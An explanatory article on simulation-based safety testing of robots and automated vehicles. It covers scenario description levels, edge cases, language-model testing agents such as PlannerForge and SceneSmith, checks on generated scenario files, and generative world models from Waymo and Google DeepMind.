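# Automated simulation testing of robots: AI agents, scenarios generated from text prompts, and what the tests prove about safety

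## What is a simulated stress test, and why hand it to AI agents?

A simulated stress test runs a robot's control software inside a virtual world that an engineer or another program has deliberately made difficult. The software receives artificial sensor readings and issues commands. A physics simulator then uses explicit equations and 3D models to compute the resulting motion and contact. Collisions cause no real damage, and the engineer can replay the same moment with one detail changed. Developers of self-driving cars worked out most of the method and vocabulary, which makers of robot arms, drones and warehouse robots now use too. The newest part is the testing agent, a language model with tools that writes the test situations, runs them, reads the results and chooses the next ones.

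The system under test is the robot, or the part of its software, whose behaviour the test examines. Often that part is the policy, the program (usually a trained neural network) that turns what the robot senses into actions. A scenario describes a place, the objects and other actors in it, and what happens over time. An episode is one run of a scenario from start to end.

Unlike the older automated guided vehicle, a mobile robot in a warehouse makes its own decisions and needs no guiding infrastructure in the building (Keith and La, 2024, *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment*). Suppose one is carrying a load along an aisle between tall shelves. The shelves hide the crossing passage at the end of the aisle, and a worker steps out from behind them.

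Whether the robot should cope depends on its operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to work safely. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, take the term from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE's definition for cars covers surroundings, geography, time of day and road features. The warehouse robot's domain might be a level indoor floor, lighting above some minimum, people on foot and no forklifts.

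Each episode also needs a verdict of pass or fail, which can come from a rule, a model or a person. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) uses the term "test case" only for a scenario that comes with pass/fail criteria. At the blind corner, the rule might be that the robot must not touch the worker and must reach the end of the aisle within a minute. The second condition is needed because a robot that never moved would meet the first.

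Whether a robot passes a test can depend on the rule used to judge it. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room while avoiding obstacles. In 50 episodes in one crowded layout, the robot finished its task 43 times, ran out of time twice and ended at a wrong tile five times. It also hit obstacles 144 times. If the robot only has to finish the task to pass, its pass rate is 86%, but it failed the researchers' safety requirement of zero collisions.

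### Three levels of scenario

A simulator can't run the sentence "a worker steps out at a blind corner" as written. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) explain that safety experts have to discuss hazards in ordinary language, while test equipment needs exact, machine-readable values. They proposed three levels of description to meet both needs.

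A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a car following a truck through a curve in the right-hand lane of a motorway. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, such as lane width, curve radius and the position of each vehicle, and gives each a range. It can also include probabilities and conditions, so "follows" becomes the condition that the truck is ahead of the car. A simulator can run only a concrete scenario, which fixes one value for every parameter.

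The warehouse sentence is a functional scenario. The table shows a logical version of it and one of the many concrete scenarios that version covers. All the figures are illustrative.

| Parameter | Range (logical scenario) | One value (concrete scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's speed | 0.5–2.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Robot's load | 0–200 kg | 150 kg |
| Friction coefficient of the floor | 0.3–0.8 | 0.5 |
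| Gap between robot and shelving | 0.3–1.5 m | 0.6 m |
| Width of the aisle | 2–4 m | 2.5 m |
| Robot's distance from the worker's path when the worker comes into view | 0.5–5.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Worker's walking speed | 0.5–2.5 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Angle between the two paths | 45–135° | 90° |
| Lighting | 50–500 lux | 200 lux |
| Share of light that the worker's clothing reflects | 5–90% | 20% |

Zhang and colleagues assume that a logical scenario always covers less than the functional one behind it, because nobody can list every parameter that matters. Here, the sentence covers a worker who stops halfway or walks backwards pulling a trolley, but the table has no row for either, so no run that a tester draws from it will include them.

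*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of "concrete" scenario. One fixes attributes, as the table does, and the other fixes whole trajectories. The difference matters in practice for a robot that reacts to what it meets, because the tester can set how fast the worker walks, but the robot's path depends on how it reacts during the episode.

### Edge cases and critical scenarios

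An edge case is a rare situation at or near the limits of the operational design domain. A critical scenario carries a safety risk, whether it is rare or common. People often confuse the two. A situation can be both, but an edge case doesn't always carry a safety risk.

A blind corner where people step out many times a shift, in good light and with the robot moving at middling speed, is a critical scenario but not an edge case. An edge case can also be harmless, as when the same robot crosses a closed, empty section at night with the lamps at the lowest level its makers allow. Hodge and colleagues report another harmless edge case from their circular room. Obstacles lay across the most direct routes between the tiles, and the layout looked difficult, but the robot completed all 50 episodes without a collision.

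Zhang and colleagues also divide critical scenarios into two parts. One is a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the system, such as glare that makes a camera miss a vehicle. The other is a situation in which the mistake can do harm, such as a short gap to the vehicle in front. Glare from an open loading door might blind the warehouse robot for half a second without consequence, unless the worker steps out at that moment.

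*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) finds no unified definition of an edge case in the literature. In one proposal it reports, an edge case is an extreme value of a single parameter, and a "corner case" is a rare combination of ordinary values. Other authors treat the two terms as synonyms, and some use both to mean critical scenarios. A developer's claim to have tested ten thousand edge cases therefore means little unless the developer defines the term.

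### Why hand-written tests run out

If each of the ten parameters in the table has just five possible values, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, concrete scenarios. An engineer who needed five minutes to write each one would work for about 400 years. A simulator that took ten seconds per episode, running one at a time, would need about three years to run them all.

Those figures are favourable because they assume one episode per scenario and only five values per parameter. Many policies choose partly at random, so one episode per scenario proves little. Hodge and colleagues ran 50, which would turn 9.8 million scenarios into 488 million episodes. Using nine values per parameter instead of five would make 3.5 billion scenarios. Menzel and colleagues point out that continuous ranges can always be divided into finer steps, so there is no limit to the number of concrete scenarios.

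Starting from the middle of every range and changing one parameter at a time takes only 41 runs, but it can miss dangers, which often arise from combinations of values. If the robot reacts instantly and friction alone limits its braking, it needs v²/(2μg) metres to stop, where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration of gravity. That distance is 0.14 m with middle values, 0.37 m if only the speed is raised to its maximum, and 0.27 m if only the floor is changed to the slipperiest. Since the worker never comes into view closer than 0.5 m, all 41 runs end safely. But when top speed, the slipperiest floor and the shortest view occur together, the robot needs 0.68 m to stop and has only 0.5 m, so it hits the worker. Hodge and colleagues describe the same effect with furniture, where an obstacle in one spot may be a hazard only when other obstacles stand in particular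 places.

### From scripts to agents

Carmakers used to demonstrate the safety of driver-assistance systems by driving long distances on test grounds and public roads, which Menzel and colleagues considered too expensive for more automated vehicles. The alternative was to script scenarios for a simulator. An engineer writes down a situation and the expected behaviour, and the simulator repeats it on demand, but the script covers only what the engineer thought of.

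Random variation came next. A program draws values at random from the ranges and runs the resulting tests. This takes little effort and covers a wide variety of situations, but the robot handles most of them well. In the circular room, the robot finished its task in about 80% of the episodes with random layouts, and the rare, very bad layouts turned up only by chance.

Automated search uses each test result to choose the next scenario. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 86 papers on critical scenarios from 2017 to 2020, call this guided search, as opposed to naive sampling. In *Generating Edge Cases for Testing Autonomous Vehicles Using Real-World Data* (2023), Karunakaran, Berrio Perez and Worrall built a set of parameters from recorded driving. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to find the values that made the system under test fail.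 A person still has to choose the parameters and define the reward, and the search can vary only those parameters.

Language models loosened that restriction. In *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*, Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) criticize older generators for limited variety and unrealistic cases, and see potential in general-purpose models that accept text, maps and sensor data. *PlannerForge* (2026), which presents a system for testing the software that plans a car's path, lists several earlier systems. LCTGen (2023) generated traffic on real maps from a written description. TARGET (2025) translated traffic rules into a formal test language, and LLM-attacker (2025) adjusted the paths of hostile vehicles in response to earlier runs. Nearly all of this early work concerned driving.

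A model that writes scenarios becomes a testing agent when it receives the results of each batch before writing the next. A script works from a list or a set of ranges, whereas an agent starts from the safety requirements and a description of the robot and its surroundings, and can in principle generate a scenario with the worker and the trolley. It can also attach a plain description to every scenario, which helps an engineer sort the failures afterwards. Hodge and colleagues traced two of their three worst layouts to one phrase in the agent's descriptions, about dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point.

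The researchers compared 512 layouts from the agent with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot failed and collided more often on the agent's layouts, many of which had a recognisable design, such as a circle, a T-junction or an arc that blocked the way. However, the agent mostly chose ten obstacles and twenty tiles, the permitted maximum, while the random generators spread their choices over a range. Crowding alone may explain part of the gap, and a random generator fixed at the maximum would have been a stronger baseline. The agent also covered the floor less evenly, and the researchers recommend it as a supplement to random generation.

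Agents follow instructions less dependably than scripts do. Some of those layouts contained more than ten obstacles, although the prompt forbade it. Developers have responded by limiting what the model may do. *AutonomyLens* (2026), whose example scenarios include drones in gusty wind with poor satellite positioning, treats the model's output as a proposal that still needs checking and review. *IR-SIM* (2026), a simulator for robot navigation, gives agents ready-made skills for editing short scenario files, so the model has less code to get wrong.

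### One simulator for training and testing

Training a robot policy in simulation requires varied scenes, a way to run the policy in them, and a score to use as a reward. Testing requires the same things but uses the score to reach a verdict, so developers tend to build one set of tools for both. NVIDIA, which sells much of the hardware and software involved, announced simulation tools for AI agents in July 2026. The announcement, CGW's *NVIDIA Agent Toolkit expands with new Omniverse libraries* (2026), describes the virtual worlds as places where robots are both trained and tested.

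Reusing training software for tests becomes a problem if the scenarios are reused too. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark for robot arms, whose test tasks were the training tasks with the objects shifted almost imperceptibly. The policies tested were vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They succeeded more than 90% of the time, but when the researchers moved the objects further or altered the tasks, success fell to zero or near it in most cases. One policy, given the instruction to pick up the salad dressing, reached for a can of soup that stood in its place. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also reports that the arms kept carrying out the original task after the testers changed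 the target in the instruction.

A high score on familiar scenes can thus come from memory alone. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* makes the same point about policies trained and tested in the same simulated environment. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* is a safety case for a pedestrian-braking component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. To guard against this kind of memorization, this one requires verification data that was not used in training.

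Training and testing in the same simulator does not by itself break that rule. Hodge and colleagues trained their policy in the same circular room they used for testing, on about 15 million random scenarios, but with five movable obstacles of the smallest size. The tests used up to ten obstacles, some of them three times as large. The rule becomes harder to keep once the tests find failures. Hodge and colleagues propose adding the layouts where the robot failed to its training, then testing it again on those layouts and on new ones. After that training, the robot may pass an old layout only because it has learned that arrangement of obstacles, so evidence that the problem is fixed has to come from the new layouts.

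## How does a text prompt become a scenario a simulator can run?

A language model could try to write a whole simulation program from one sentence. Several recent systems give it a smaller job. The model turns the request into a short structured file, and ordinary software fetches the map and the objects, checks the result and loads it into the simulator. (Some systems generate video of the scene instead and need no such file.)

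*PlannerForge*, which covers only driving, splits the work of generating a scenario between a language model and conventional programs. Suppose a user asks for a Munich intersection with light traffic and a turning truck. The language model fills in five fields in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values: location, road types, traffic density, vehicle mix and duration. A program then downloads the roads from OpenStreetMap, a free public map. SUMO, a traffic simulator, adds vehicles that follow one another and change lanes by fixed rules. A converter saves the result in the format of CommonRoad, a public collection of driving scenarios. Finally, the user or the model picks the car to test, and a program gives it a starting point and a goal.

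Because the model never writes a road or a vehicle's path in this process, it can't produce a lane that leads nowhere or a truck that turns on the spot. Its output can still fail to match the request, for example by specifying the wrong city.

Scenarios can also be written in formats other than JSON. YAML holds the same kind of information with less punctuation. OpenSCENARIO is a standard for driving simulators that specifies what each road user does and when. Scenic is a programming language in which an author can write a range or a probability distribution instead of a single value, so one Scenic program can describe a logical scenario.

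### The warehouse sentence as a file

For the request "A worker steps out at a blind corner while the robot is carrying a load," the concrete scenario from the earlier table might look like this in YAML. The field names are illustrative, since every simulator defines its own.

```yaml
world:
  aisle_width_m: 2.5
  shelf_gap_m: 0.6
  floor_friction: 0.5
  light_lux: 200
robot:
  model: warehouse_cart
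  load_kg: 150
  speed_mps: 1.5
  distance_to_corner_m: 10
worker:
  model: adult_walking
  clothing_reflectance: 0.2
  path_angle_deg: 90
  speed_mps: 1.4
  appears_when_robot_is_m: 2.0
  action: cross_aisle
pass_if:
  contacts: 0
  end_of_aisle_within_s: 60
```

The two "model" lines name 3D models, which the loader fetches from a library. The sentence supplied the worker, the corner and the load, but the numbers come from either the language model's guesses or defaults chosen by the developers. *PlannerForge* uses defaults. Of its 200 test requests for new scenarios, only 21 stated a duration and 55 mentioned traffic density, so both came from the defaults for most requests. The language models followed nearly all of the defaults when the prompt listed them, but only about half when it didn't. The prompt of such a test doesn't show how fast the robot was going, so the file has to be kept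 with the result.

A tester can now ask for variations in plain words.

| Request | Change in the file |
|---|---|
| "Combine the worst speed, floor and view." | `speed_mps: 2.0`, `floor_friction: 0.3`, `appears_when_robot_is_m: 0.5` |
| "The worker stops halfway." | `action: stop_in_aisle` |
| "A forklift comes out instead." | `model: forklift`, `speed_mps: 2.5`, and no line for clothing |

The first variation is the collision worked out earlier. It changes only numbers, so a simple script could have produced it. A language model can add the worker who stops halfway, whom the table of ranges left out, by writing a new value for "action". The file will run only if the simulator already has that action or somebody programs it. The forklift scenario will probably run too, but the robot's makers excluded forklifts from its operational design domain, so hitting one doesn't show that the robot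 breaks its specification.

### Four checks on a generated file

A scenario file can run and still be useless as a test. Before anyone relies on the result, the file must have valid syntax and describe a situation that is physically possible, matches the prompt, and lies within the operational design domain. Testers may deliberately go outside that domain, but they must then label the test accordingly.

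A syntax error as small as a missing colon can stop the warehouse file from loading. In *PlannerForge*, gpt-oss 20B, a small open model, had to redirect vehicles by rewriting their route files, and with one style of prompt only 71.5% of its files were well formed. A well-formed file may still fail to run. When Gemini 3 Flash had to add or remove one vehicle without a description of the format, 98.5% of its files had the right vehicle count, but only 49% ran in the traffic simulator. With the format rules in the prompt, 98.5% ran.

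A scenario can run in a simulator and still be physically impossible. *PlannerForge* compares its edits with those of an earlier tool, From-Words-to-Collisions (2025), which writes vehicle coordinates directly. All 200 scenarios the older tool edited could run, but only 31% were physically valid. In the others, vehicles moved in ways no real vehicle could. *PlannerForge* sends traffic changes through SUMO, and 94.8% to 100% of its edits were valid, depending on the type of edit. In the warehouse, the equivalent mistake would be a worker who starts inside a shelf, or a robot that brakes from 2 m/s to a standstill in 10 cm on a slippery floor.

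**Agreement with the prompt.** *PlannerForge* lets users ask for a vehicle to drive urgently, cautiously or in one of several other styles, each defined by a set of numbers. When the prompt left out those numbers, most of the generated files ran, but no model matched the requested style in more than 1% of cases. This result is weak evidence about the models' ability, because the prompt didn't define the styles. When the prompt included the definitions, eight of the ten configurations matched the style in at least 97% of cases.

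A scenario file can match the wording of a request without serving its purpose. In another experiment, *PlannerForge* gave the three vehicles nearest the tested car an aggressive driving style to make the scenarios more dangerous. In 23 of 84 pairs, the scenario became more dangerous, and in 18 it became less so. The number of scenarios in the most dangerous category doubled from 10 to 20, but the overall shift could have been due to chance (p = 0.44).

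Some mismatches between the prompt and the scenario appear only when the simulation runs. Suppose the warehouse file made the worker set off at the start of the run, 3 m from the crossing point, instead of waiting until the robot was near. At 1.4 m/s, the worker would reach that point in about two seconds. The robot, with 10 m to cover at 1.5 m/s, would arrive more than four seconds later, when the aisle was empty. It would pass without having to avoid anyone, even though the file contained everything the prompt described. A program can catch this by measuring how close the robot and the worker came to each other. Explicit limits also need checking, since the agent in the circular room placed more obstacles than its prompt allowed.

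*PlannerForge*'s closest equivalent to an operational design domain check is a rule that the vehicle under test must be a car. Of the 200 requests, 42 asked for a motorcycle, bicycle or scooter instead. For these, *PlannerForge* prompts the model to put the requested vehicle into the surrounding traffic and test a car. The resulting file no longer matches the request, and a user who doesn't look closely may think the system tested a cyclist.

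Refusing would be clearer, but models have to learn from the prompt when to refuse. The researchers tested nine requests to change planner settings that don't exist. GPT-5.4 mini refused none of them with a bare prompt, four when the prompt included the format rules, and all nine when it included examples of refusals.

A full domain check would compare every field with the makers' limits, such as 200 lux with the minimum lighting level. It could only cover conditions that have a field. The warehouse robot's domain requires a level floor, but the file above has no field for slope, so the check could not test whether the floor is level.

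### What reference material and fixed formats contribute

Many of these failures come from missing information. *IR-SIM*, the two-dimensional simulator for mobile robots, identifies two gaps. A language model may know only some of the simulator's commands, and the scenario file doesn't show what a built-in behaviour will lead to. For example, the file can set the rule pedestrians use to avoid one another, but you have to run the simulation to see whether two of them get stuck in a doorway.

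The simulator therefore comes with five "skills", packages of instructions and reference sheets for language models. They contain the permitted fields, templates for running a scene and tested settings for the behaviours. To measure their effect, the researchers wrote 13 briefs for scenes with obstacles, pedestrians or several robots. Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 attempted each brief three times, without being able to run anything. A separate program then checked whether each scene ran and whether it met every condition in the brief.

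| Model | Skills | Scene ran | Met every condition | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no | 89.7% | 87.2% | 204 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 100% | 94.9% | 98 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no | 94.9% | 61.5% | 92 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | yes | 100% | 94.9% | 41 s |

The skills raised the smaller model's count of valid scenes from 24 to 37 out of 39. The larger model gained only three valid scenes, and it did slightly better, with 38, in a rival simulator where it had no skills and wrote ordinary code. The skills helped it mainly with speed and cost, which both improved by about half. The researchers chose briefs that needed no special control code and solved all 13 by hand beforehand. The results are therefore weak evidence about requests for behaviour that the simulator lacks, and the worker who stops halfway might be such a request.

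Five people also built one of the simpler scenes. They took about 20 minutes each, and three of the five scenes met every condition. The larger model with skills succeeded in all three of its attempts at the same scene, but these samples are too small to rank people against models.

A fixed schema restricts the model's output more than reference material does, because it lists the fields that a file must contain and the values each may take. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) used one to produce 300,000 driving scenarios. For each scenario, a program picks values for seven attributes: the type of situation, driver behaviour, environment, road layout, the car's objective, difficulty and traffic density. It puts these into a prompt along with numerical limits. In a hard scenario, the time-to-collision (the time left before two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed) can be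 as short as 1.5 seconds. The model must return a single JSON object and no comment. Software checks the object against the schema, repairs it or tries again up to a fixed number of times if it is invalid, and removes duplicates.

Some of the rules prevent physically unrealistic scenarios. No vehicle may have a negative speed or accelerate at more than 6 m/s², and a car approaching a traffic light must start at least 30 m before the stop line. Other rules restrict what the scenarios can represent. Every road must have at least two lanes and a speed limit between 60 and 140 km/h, so the schema cannot represent a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, where a pedestrian might well step out.

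The rules for labelling the outcome are also narrow. An episode counts as "safe goal" only if the car stopped at a red light and then crossed on green, so the published rules would label a clean motorway merge "inefficient". A flaw in a schema affects every file that follows it, which here could be all 300,000.

### How many requests survive the whole process

*PlannerForge*, which researchers at the Technical University of Munich and University College London released in September 2026, combines the separate steps in one system with six modules. A router sends each chat message to the module that should handle it. The generation module builds new scenarios, the selection module searches a database of more than 500 existing ones, and the modification module edits routes, driving styles, the number of vehicles or the goal. The testing module runs the planner and can change its settings. The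 analysis module explains the results in words. The researchers didn't score these explanations, and they warn that the logs don't support some of the module's claims.

They tested eight language models in ten configurations, which they count as ten models. Five ran through commercial services: Qwen3.6-plus, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen3.6 35B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss 20B ran on a single workstation, the first two both with and without their built-in reasoning mode. The choice of model hardly affected scenario generation, where every configuration reached a best score of about 0.95 out of 1. The configurations differed more in database search, where the best model returned only suitable scenarios for 88% of requests and the weakest configurations did so for less than 70%.

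The researchers also ran 200 requests through the whole chain, with each stage working on what the previous one had actually produced.

| Requests left after | Qwen3.6-plus (commercial) | Qwen3.6 35B (open) |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 192 | 192 |
| Selection | 181 | 170 |
| Modification | 165 | 156 |
| Test run | 165 | 156 |
| Share retained | 83% | 78% |

Each scenario took about two minutes or less. A tester who wants 10,000 usable scenarios would need roughly 12,000 requests. Edits that rerouted, added or removed a vehicle failed 12–17% of the time, while changes to the car's goal never failed. An even loss would be tolerable, but this one leaves the tester with proportionally fewer changes to traffic than they asked for.

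The researchers compared *PlannerForge*'s scenario generation with that of Scenario Factory 2.0, an older tool that builds scenarios by fixed rules. From 200 requests, *PlannerForge* produced 193 executable scenarios and the older tool produced 144. *PlannerForge* also included 92–96% of the cities, roads and vehicles that users had asked for, but took about ten times as long per scenario. The older tool can't take sentences as input, so the researchers gave it only the name of the city, and it could not act on the requests for roads and vehicles.

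The planner crashed in 20.0% of the *PlannerForge* scenarios, compared with 6.1% of the others. The new scenarios may be harder in a useful way, but the other vehicles in *PlannerForge* follow fixed paths and don't react to the car under test. Real drivers in those vehicles might have prevented some of the crashes by braking.

Finally, a language model was used to improve the planner, which rates each possible path by a weighted sum of penalties for things like harsh acceleration and closeness to obstacles. The model rewrote the weights. On 400 scenarios, the share in which the car reached its goal safely rose from 50.4% to 70.2%, and the collision rate fell from 19.0% to 8.4%.

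*PlannerForge* scored the new weights on the same batches it used for tuning and describes no separate test set, so the weights may fit the peculiarities of those scenarios. This is less of a concern than usual because all 15 rounds of tuning, on batches of five different sizes, returned identical weights. The planner always behaves the same way for a given scenario and set of weights, so scores could differ between rounds of the same size only if the scenarios did. The same weights evidently helped on several batches, though the batches may have shared some scenarios.

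This makes overfitting less likely, but it also suggests that the model's answer didn't depend on which scenarios had failed. The model may simply have produced sensible, cautious weights to replace a hand-set default that succeeded only half the time. Testing on scenarios not used in the tuning would give a cleaner measurement.

### Building a room from a description

Driving systems can take their roads from a public map, but no such map exists for the contents of kitchen cupboards, so a test for a robot arm needs software that makes rooms and objects. *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute that builds a furnished room or house from a text prompt.

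The system built by Pfaff and colleagues creates a scene in stages, starting with the floor plan, then adding furniture, objects on walls and ceilings, and finally small things that a robot can pick up. Each stage uses three agents, all models that handle both images and text. The designer places objects. The critic scores the scene and comments on it, but can't move anything. The orchestrator decides whether to accept the scene or ask for another round, and it restores an earlier version if the scores fall. Pfaff and colleagues separate the critic from the designer because a model that judges its own proposal tends to overlook mistakes.

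To make a solid object such as a bowl, the system generates a picture of it, cuts the bowl out of the picture and reconstructs its 3D shape. A model then estimates the bowl's mass, centre of mass and friction. Cupboards and drawers come from an existing library because generators don't yet reliably produce working hinges and runners. Newly made objects are useful for testing because the robot's policy can't have memorized them in training.

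The designer's placements needn't be physically exact, because ordinary software pushes overlapping objects apart and lets everything settle under simulated gravity, once after the furniture stage and again after the small objects are added. In the finished scenes, fewer than 2% of objects overlapped, compared with 3–29% for other generators, and 95.6% stayed where they were, compared with 8–61%. The rooms were also fuller, with an average of 71 objects compared with 11 to 23. These results don't show that the estimated masses are right. A jar that weighs half as much as it should will still stand stably on its shelf, but it will be too easy for the robot to lift.

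In one study, 205 participants judged *SceneSmith* scenes more realistic than those of rival systems in 92.2% of comparisons and closer to the prompt in 91.5%. Participants compared generated scenes with each other, some of them sparsely furnished, so the results don't measure how closely a scene resembles a real home.

The system can also run the whole evaluation of a policy. It turns a plain-language task into descriptions of different rooms, builds them and has the simulated robot attempt the task. Another model then classifies each attempt as a success or failure, using images and the recorded positions of objects. According to MIT's *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data* (2026), the robot often failed when researchers tested it in 100 generated spaces. People agreed with the model's classifications more than 99% of the time, but such high agreement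 is easier to reach if most attempts are obvious failures.

The article's main argument that its generated scenes are realistic is that a policy trained largely on real-world data moved an apple from a bowl to a cutting board in one of them. This shows that the policy could handle the images and objects in that scene, but not that it would fail in the same places in a real kitchen.

Time is the main practical limit. MIT says a single scene can take several hours. At three hours each, 100 scenes built one after another would take more than 12 days. *Scene-Designer* (2026) tries to reduce wasted work by training the critic, which compares possible edits and discards the weaker ones before the system makes them. In its published examples, the system made fewer unnecessary changes.

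### Why requests for rare cases can produce familiar ones

All these systems rely on a language model for scenario ideas, and the model builds its answer from words that are likely to follow the prompt, based on the text it learned from. If a tester asks for a rare warehouse accident, the model is likely to produce one that people often write about, such as a forklift reversing into somebody. It is less likely to produce an accident caused by a strip of loose plastic wrap under one wheel, which may be just as dangerous but which fewer people have described.

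Asking the model again doesn't necessarily produce a different answer, because each call starts without a record of earlier answers unless the program supplies one. Many testers also set the model to choose the most probable word at every step, which makes results easier to reproduce but also more alike. *PlannerForge* reports 15 tuning rounds with this setting, all of which returned the same weights.

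*AgentDrive* provides some measured evidence of uneven coverage. Its designers included sandstorms, hail, foggy nights and blinding low sun among the possible conditions, and they tried to spread the scenarios evenly across the options. About a third of the 300,000 scenarios are easy, a third medium and a third hard, but most take place by day, in clear weather and with good visibility. Ferrag and colleagues regard this as realistic, and it may be, but it leaves fewer tests for rare conditions. The imbalance could come from the list of options, the way the program drew from it, or the language models.

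The agent's crowded layouts for the circular room were similarly lopsided. Other evidence on variety is weaker. *PlannerForge* produced seven classes of road user, compared with four from Scenario Factory 2.0. One of the *SceneSmith* researchers gave MIT an impression rather than a measurement, calling its more than 1,300 scenes "insanely creative and diverse".

A tester can measure variety with entropy, which Ferrag and colleagues tried to maximize for each attribute. If an attribute's values occur with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Four kinds of weather in equal shares give 2 bits. If 85% of the scenarios have clear weather and the other three kinds have 5% each, the entropy falls to 0.85 bits, so the tester can see that the set is lopsided before running any scenarios.

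Scenarios can score well on every field separately and still repeat the same combinations. Suppose half the scenarios are foggy and half take place at night. Each field then has an entropy of 1 bit, whether fog occurs equally by day and by night or only at night. If the tester treats weather and time of day as one combined field, its entropy is 2 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second. To avoid missing combinations, a program can choose them and leave the model to fill in only the details, as long as another program checks that the finished files contain the chosen values.

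## What do generative world models add to test scenarios?

A scenario file can use only what the simulator already contains. To put an elephant on a road, someone has to build a 3D elephant, animate its walk and specify how its hide reflects light and laser pulses. A world model avoids that work. It is a neural network, trained on large amounts of video, that generates what the robot would sense next, given its actions. The tester describes the elephant in words or supplies a picture of one.

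### How a robot runs inside a world model

An episode starts from one observation, usually an image from each of the robot's cameras. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes the loop that follows. The policy π takes the observation oₜ, the robot's own state sₜ (such as its joint angles) and the instruction l, and outputs an action aₜ = π(oₜ, sₜ, l). The world model generates the next observation from that action and the frames so far. The policy then acts on the generated observation, and the loop repeats until the episode ends.

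A physics simulator alternates with the policy in the same way, but it does different work at each step.

| | Physics simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|
| What it keeps between steps | Position, speed and mass of every object | Recent frames, or a compressed form of them |
| How it produces the next step | Equations of motion and contact, then a drawn image | A learned prediction of the next image |
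| What people supply | 3D models, masses, friction values | Training video, and a starting image or prompt |
| How to make the floor slippery | Change one number | Show or describe a wet floor |
| How to tell whether the robot touched the worker | Read the contact record | Judge from the images |

The last two rows matter for the warehouse test because its file set the floor's friction to 0.5 and required zero contacts. A world model normally provides no way to set friction or count contacts.

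Errors build up over time in both physics simulators and world models. In a physics simulator, a slightly wrong friction value carries a sliding box further and further from its correct position, but the box itself doesn't change. A world model takes its own output as input, so a smudge in one frame feeds into the next, and objects can change shape, vanish or appear. Suppose, for illustration, that a model generates ten frames a second and each frame has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a lasting mistake. An eight-second episode then has about an 8% chance of containing such a mistake, and a one-minute episode about 45%. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* that Google released Genie 4, its newest general-purpose world model, on 27 October 2026, and acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift over time.

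### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026 Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, announced a world model for testing its driving system, the Waymo Driver. Waymo built it on Genie 3, the predecessor of Genie 4. The company's reasoning is that most driving simulators learn only from their makers' own road recordings, whereas Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained the model further, so that it produces lidar data as well as camera images. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.)

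Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can replay a recorded event with different driving actions, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can alter the layout of a scene, including the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also use text prompts to change the weather or the time of day, or to produce a whole new scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and the elephant. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there. Waymo considers these simulations the most realistic because they start from real footage.

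Waymo claims that the model stays realistic when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, unlike methods that reconstruct a scene from recorded images. It also claims that a more efficient version can run longer scenes with much less computation, and that simulating rare events creates "a more rigorous safety benchmark". The announcement supports these claims with example videos but no measurements. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also notes that Waymo shared no benchmark results or independent evaluation.

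For ordinary traffic, Waymo could check the model by regenerating events that its cars have recorded and comparing the Waymo Driver's decisions in the two versions. It can't do that for situations its cars have never met, so nobody knows whether a real elephant would produce the same lidar points. Recordings can't answer the question about yielding either, because the answer depends on how other drivers would have reacted to something the car never did.

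### Google DeepMind's comparison with real robots

Google DeepMind published a comparison with real trials in December 2025, though for robot arms rather than cars. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) built a simulator by further training Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on recordings of robots at work. The simulator generates the frames that should follow from the current image and a sequence of planned robot poses. It tiles the views from four cameras (overhead, side and one on each wrist) into a single picture, which helps keep them consistent.

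Researchers tested eight versions of a vision-language-action policy, Gemini Robotics On-Device, on a two-armed robot. The five tasks included putting grapes into one compartment of a box and a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The researchers made 80 combinations of scene and instruction by moving the objects and rewording the instructions, sometimes with typos or in Spanish. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and people watched the video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The researchers checked the simulation's predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

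In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were consistently too low. The researchers don't isolate the cause, though a badly generated contact can make an episode fail when it would have succeeded on the real robot.

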